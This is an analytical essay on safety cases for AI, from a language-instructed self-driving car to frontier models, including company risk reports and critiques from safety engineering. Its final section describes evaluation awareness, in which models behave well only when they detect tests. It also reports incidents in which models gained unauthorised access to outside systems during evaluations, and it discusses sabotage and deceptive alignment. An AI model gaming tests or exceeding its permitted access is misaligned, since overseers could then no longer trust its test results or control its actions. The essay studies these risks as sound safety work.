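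The language input creates a new hazard, because the car may obey a passenger when it should not. A passenger might tell it to reverse while someone is standing behind it, or to speed up as a traffic light turns yellow. The team extended the usual automotive hazard analysis to cover this:

1. They listed five functions, including interpreting the camera image, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and considered how each could fail.
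2. They combined these failures with nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and rated how severe, likely and controllable each hazardous event was.
3. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.
4. They turned the results into two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting suitable ones.

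The top of the resulting argument runs roughly as follows:

- Goal: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
  - Context: it runs in CARLA, its sensor is a camera, and other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly.
  - Goal: it processes the camera's information properly.
  - Goal: it rejects dangerous instructions, argued over each driving situation.
  - Goal: it accepts safe instructions, argued in the same way.

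Most of this is ordinary safety engineering, and it works because a car has a limited set of manoeuvres. The difficulty is deciding which instructions are dangerous. "Overtake" is safe on an empty, straight road and deadly before a blind bend. Yu and colleagues recognise that the answer depends heavily on context and want engineers to label instructions explicitly as safe or dangerous. But nobody can list every instruction in every situation, so labelling runs into the specification problem again.

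The analysis also gives too little weight to the danger of refusing instructions. Yu and colleagues want the car to accept safe instructions so that it reaches its destination without too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, refusing could be a hazard, for instance if a passenger shouts "stop" after seeing a child the camera has missed. The safe events carry no risk rating, so engineers cannot use the method to rank this danger against the others.

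Yu and colleagues leave further claims to future work, including robustness to ambiguous or malicious instructions and to inconsistencies in what the system perceives. Ambiguity is a large omission, since people often say things like "turn left here" when there are two possible turnings. The stated context also limits the top claim to the simulator, so the argument does not yet support driving on a real road.

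### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, cannot start a safety case from specific manoeuvres, as they could for a car. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the outcome to avoid, a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths. Its safety case is a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause one. Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument and expect developers to need different ones as models become more powerful.

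| Argument | What the developer claims | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Testers may fail to find an ability that the model has |
| Control | Existing safeguards would prevent a catastrophe | The safeguards have to work against deliberate attempts to defeat them |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour so far may not continue |
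| Deference | AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model safe | The advisers may share the model's flaws |

An inability argument holds that if experts who are free to retrain a model cannot get useful help with a weapon from it, amateurs with ordinary access probably cannot either. The developer therefore has to show that the experts were skilled and tried hard, as well as that they failed. McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be when nobody understands the model's internal workings. They are more sceptical of deference to an AI adviser, which they consider prone to common mode failure unless the adviser is a different model with different training data.

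In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain what a safety case would add to the safety frameworks that AI companies already had. A framework is a policy for the whole company, whereas a safety case assesses one system. A company could use the safety case to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator could use it to check compliance. Part of their argument is that safety cases are already common in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars.

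### What AI companies publish now

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both included safety cases in their frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, called for a safety case to keep incidents below a set level. McDermid and colleagues object that for harms this severe, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest recording an incident whenever a safeguard has to act, so that several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. OpenAI's framework at that time relied on evaluations and on experts trying to find weaknesses, and OpenAI published the results in a "system card" for each model.

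Anthropic has since moved from safety cases towards risk reports. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) once a model could automate enough AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that the model had. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had tried the format on earlier models in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

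A rewritten policy then introduced Risk Reports, which cover all the company's public models and appear every three to six months. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry provide "a strong argument" that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. This is close to the top claim of a safety case, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Outside review is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research and the published version hides important information, or if a trust that helps to oversee the company requests it. By comparison, a nuclear operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse permission.

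In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

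The second report followed in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. In safety case terms, a claim had stayed in place while a safeguard supporting it was not working as described.

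METR also led a wider pilot study, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This is a step towards independent assessment, but the companies took part voluntarily. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of Anthropic's Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

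### The objections from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the York researchers Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, argues that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without much of the practice behind it. It adds that the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI if none of the techniques carries over.

Their main objection is that most of the proposals justify a release only after training, by arguing that testers found no dangerous behaviour. Aerospace engineers base their argument for an aircraft's safety on decisions they made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of it. For a frontier model, earlier decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or considering, before building the model, the risks of a design that hides its reasoning from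 people.

Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is followed directly by the evidence. Suppose the evidence is that experts tried 50 times to get such an attack from the model and failed every time. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of real ones, the 3/n bound on the success rate would be only as low as 6%. Someone would also have to argue that the experts were as capable as real attackers and had as much time. Without that argument, a reviewer can challenge only the test result, which may be accurate.

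The third objection is that the proposals pay too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. Conventional engineers keep a hazard log, name the person who accepts each remaining risk, and monitor the system until they retire it. A log linking Anthropic's classifiers to the claims that depended on them, along with regular checks that the classifiers were working, might have exposed the gap sooner.

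Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in GSN. The top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context. Below it are two hazardous events: the release of information relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but has others. For each, the developer argues that there are enough controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, such as filtered training data and output monitoring.

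This structure would make gaps easier to find, but much of the example is blank. The results appear as "X%", and the operational context is left for the developer to fill in. It could be critical transport infrastructure or public access over the internet, which would need very different hazard studies. The example therefore shows where the evidence would go, but not that anyone could collect enough of it.

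The original proposers have a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focused on release decisions and said that others could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed steps throughout a system's life. The emphasis on late testing also has a practical basis, because developers who discover a model's abilities only after training cannot complete an inability argument earlier. But they choose the training data and design beforehand, and they can record the hazards they considered when making those choices.

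Safety engineers disagree about what to borrow. Clymer and colleagues proposed that a separate team write a "risk case" against the model, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. McDermid and colleagues, including Habli, saw considerable merit in this. Feakins and colleagues, also including Habli, object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases.

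### Whether to ask for a safety case at all

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that writing safety cases helps people reason well. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he says the task makes researchers argue that a model is safe, which is close to Leveson's objection. He expects the effect to be worse at an AI company, because a company that could not make a good case would very likely carry on anyway. The people writing the case would then be under pressure to make the company look as good as possible.

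Greenblatt proposes that companies instead publish a report of the significant evidence for and against catastrophic risk, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, along with questions the evidence cannot settle. The report would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would check it and comment on anything the company had removed.

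Greenblatt himself raises the most serious counterargument, which concerns the burden of proof. Evidence about advanced models is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. This lack of evidence is a reason to stop if the company must show that its model is safe, but can seem like permission to continue if others must show that the model is dangerous. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not be enough to make a company stop. He would still want companies to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety.

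Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is exactly what a safety case is for. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that a new name would make authors more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

Anthropic's experience partly supports both sides. Its August report disclosed an embarrassing failure, as Greenblatt would hope. But its reports also rate each risk, and a company that rates a risk as "low" has made a safety claim, whatever it calls the document. METR argued that the evidence did not support the conclusion, which is the kind of flaw a written safety argument is supposed to expose. A risk report that reaches a conclusion therefore needs an argument too. Greenblatt's proposal avoids this only by leaving the conclusion to someone else.

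### Models that may behave differently in tests

Engineers who test a pedestrian detector assume that it will respond to an image the same way in a test as on the road. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible scenario, and respond differently. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness".

Conventional software can also do this. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. But somebody had written that code, and an investigator could find it. A general-purpose model could acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and an investigator could not find it by reading the code.

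The effect on test evidence can be severe. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests, and in real use, it fails at a rate p. The chance of a failure in any one test is then (1 − r)p, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about

3 / [(1 − r)n].

| Share of tests the model recognises | Limit on the real failure rate after 3,000 clean tests |
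|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 100% | None |

Testers don't know r and can't learn it by running more tests of the same kind. The situation could also be worse than the table shows, if the tests the model fails to recognise are the mild ones. Conservative Bayesian inference does not solve the problem, because it also assumes the failure rate is the same in tests as in use.

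Developers already treat this as a practical concern. Anthropic's policy says that the company cannot guarantee it will keep meeting its standard for misalignment, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 addresses the issue with a separate claim that the model could not undermine the assessment of its alignment, based partly on the model's unreliability at complex tasks. This argument is reasonable for one model but weakens with each more capable successor. METR reviewed the report in March 2026. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR's disagreements included concerns that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment and that some misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected.

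A model can also mistake real use for a test. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A developer therefore cannot dismiss dangerous behaviour in a test as merely a response to a simulation. The incidents were also difficult to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set, where it later found the fourth incident.

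Some of the evidence in a safety case does not depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. A record of real use can provide such evidence for common, minor harms, but developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to measure its rate. A product with a defined use can also have a conventional guard, such as a program that checks every route from a ship's voyage planner against charted depths. The developer of a frontier model has no short list of bad outcomes to check for, so it has to rely more on evidence about the model itself. Much of that evidence comes from tests that the model may be able to distinguish from real use.
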